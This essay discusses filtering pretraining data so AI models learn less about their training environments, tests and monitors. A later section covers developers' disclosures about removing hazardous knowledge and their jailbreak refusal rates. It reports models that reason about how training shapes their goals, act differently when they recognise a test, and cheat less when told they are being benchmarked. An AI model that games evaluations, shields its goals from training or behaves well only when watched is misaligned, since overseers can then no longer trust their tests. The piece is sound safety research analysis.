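In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam Tice (2026) proposes that, before pretraining a model that could be dangerous, an AI company should remove text that describes particular training environments, tests and oversight methods. One aim is to make metagaming less useful. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored when it should be working on the task. A model that knows how a test works could behave well only while it is being tested, so its developer might miss a serious fault.

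Tice cites two recent examples. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, strengthens different behaviours. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without prompting, whether a bad action now would make such actions more likely after training. In these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals.

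Evidence also suggests that models' awareness of tests affects how they act. Anthropic's auditors looked for cases in which a model internally represented the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

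A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did measure such a change. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

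Tice is confident that filtering would be "somewhat useful", but says this confidence rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Tice wants more experiments before making formal recommendations, and the research group Geodesic is running some.

In one way, this is easier than keeping weapons knowledge out. The person trying to restore weapons knowledge is usually an attacker who has the weights. Here, the developer controls the training and the tests and has no reason to restore what it removed, so it matters much less how easily a model can relearn the information. A synthetic corpus would also make the information easy to leave out. PleIAs, for instance, chose which documents about AI research and its own models went into SYNTH's seeds.

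But the model may learn about its tests without reading about them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning came from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a model trained on no documents about its graders could still learn from experience what they reward. Fable 5.2 got its information from the prompt. A filter that removes descriptions of a particular benchmark would also leave the model with the general idea of a test.

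Search is a problem here too, because a model can find reports of its predecessors' bad behaviour on the web. A forum comment on *There's no way to stop models knowing they've been rolled* gives the example of Grok 4, which looked up how Grok should act and found articles about an earlier version's offensive posts. A developer can turn off or restrict search during tests, but that makes the tests less like real use.

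*Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that keeping models unaware of tests is unlikely to work as the models improve, and that developers should instead train them to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Consistent behaviour is a better long-term goal, but to check whether a model has achieved it, developers need some tests that the model doesn't recognise. Filtering could help keep those tests usable for longer.

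How much usefulness the model loses depends on how much the developer removes. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* considers a much broader filter that would drop the main AI alignment forums and machine learning preprints. A model trained this way would be poor at helping with safety research, so the post proposes teaching it that research later, through fine-tuning, once other tests have shown that the model is safe. Tice's narrower filter would avoid most of this loss, because a model can know how reinforcement learning works in general without knowing how one company scores one test.

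Researchers could also stop publishing the sensitive details. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends sharing newly discovered risks only with people who can act on them, but acknowledges that this would exclude researchers who don't work at major organisations. Filtering lets the research stay public, but relies on every developer to remove it from their training data. Filters would still miss some copies, because people discuss well-known tests outside the original papers, in news stories and forum posts.

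Tice's proposal therefore seems most promising for details that few people have written about, such as how a particular monitor works. It would do less to hide a famous benchmark or the fact that developers test their models.

### What developers say they remove

Developers have published little about whether they keep hazardous knowledge out of their main models. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

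O'Brien and colleagues give the model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss as one example. Yet gpt-oss-120b's high score on WMDP biology suggests that the model kept most of the expert knowledge the benchmark tests, whatever OpenAI filtered. The filter may have targeted more dangerous material, which a public benchmark can't test. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described their filter in far more detail, but only as part of an experiment, and they did not say whether Anthropic had used it on any released Claude model.

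The documents for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are no more specific about weapons. The system card describes the data filtering in one general sentence, whose only example is personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports over 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, scientific and technical material, and synthetic data from GPT-5.6 and other models. OpenAI states there that it filtered the text "for quality and safety" and took steps to remove content that is illegal in the European Union, but it doesn't mention removing knowledge about weapons. Most published virology is legal, so an outsider can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI left any of it out.

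OpenAI describes its other safeguards in much more detail. It trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers alongside the model and monitors sessions in which the model uses tools. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem high-risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

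These tests are deliberately difficult, but the remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The classifiers should stop some of those attempts, although O'Brien and colleagues doubt that such systems can stop every attack. Missing knowledge would be a useful backstop because it limits what the model can reveal even when its refusals and the classifiers fail.

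A model's ignorance could also serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model stays ignorant through many kinds of tampering, its developer could argue that the model is incapable of the harm, which is a stronger claim than that it will refuse.

This backstop would be more useful for biology than for cybersecurity, where Astra's most dangerous ability is a skill. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, below its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Specific facts still matter in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI could supply them separately to approved laboratories because its model is closed. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on account limits, classifiers or monitoring, so its only safeguards are the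 model's trained behavior and the gaps in its knowledge.
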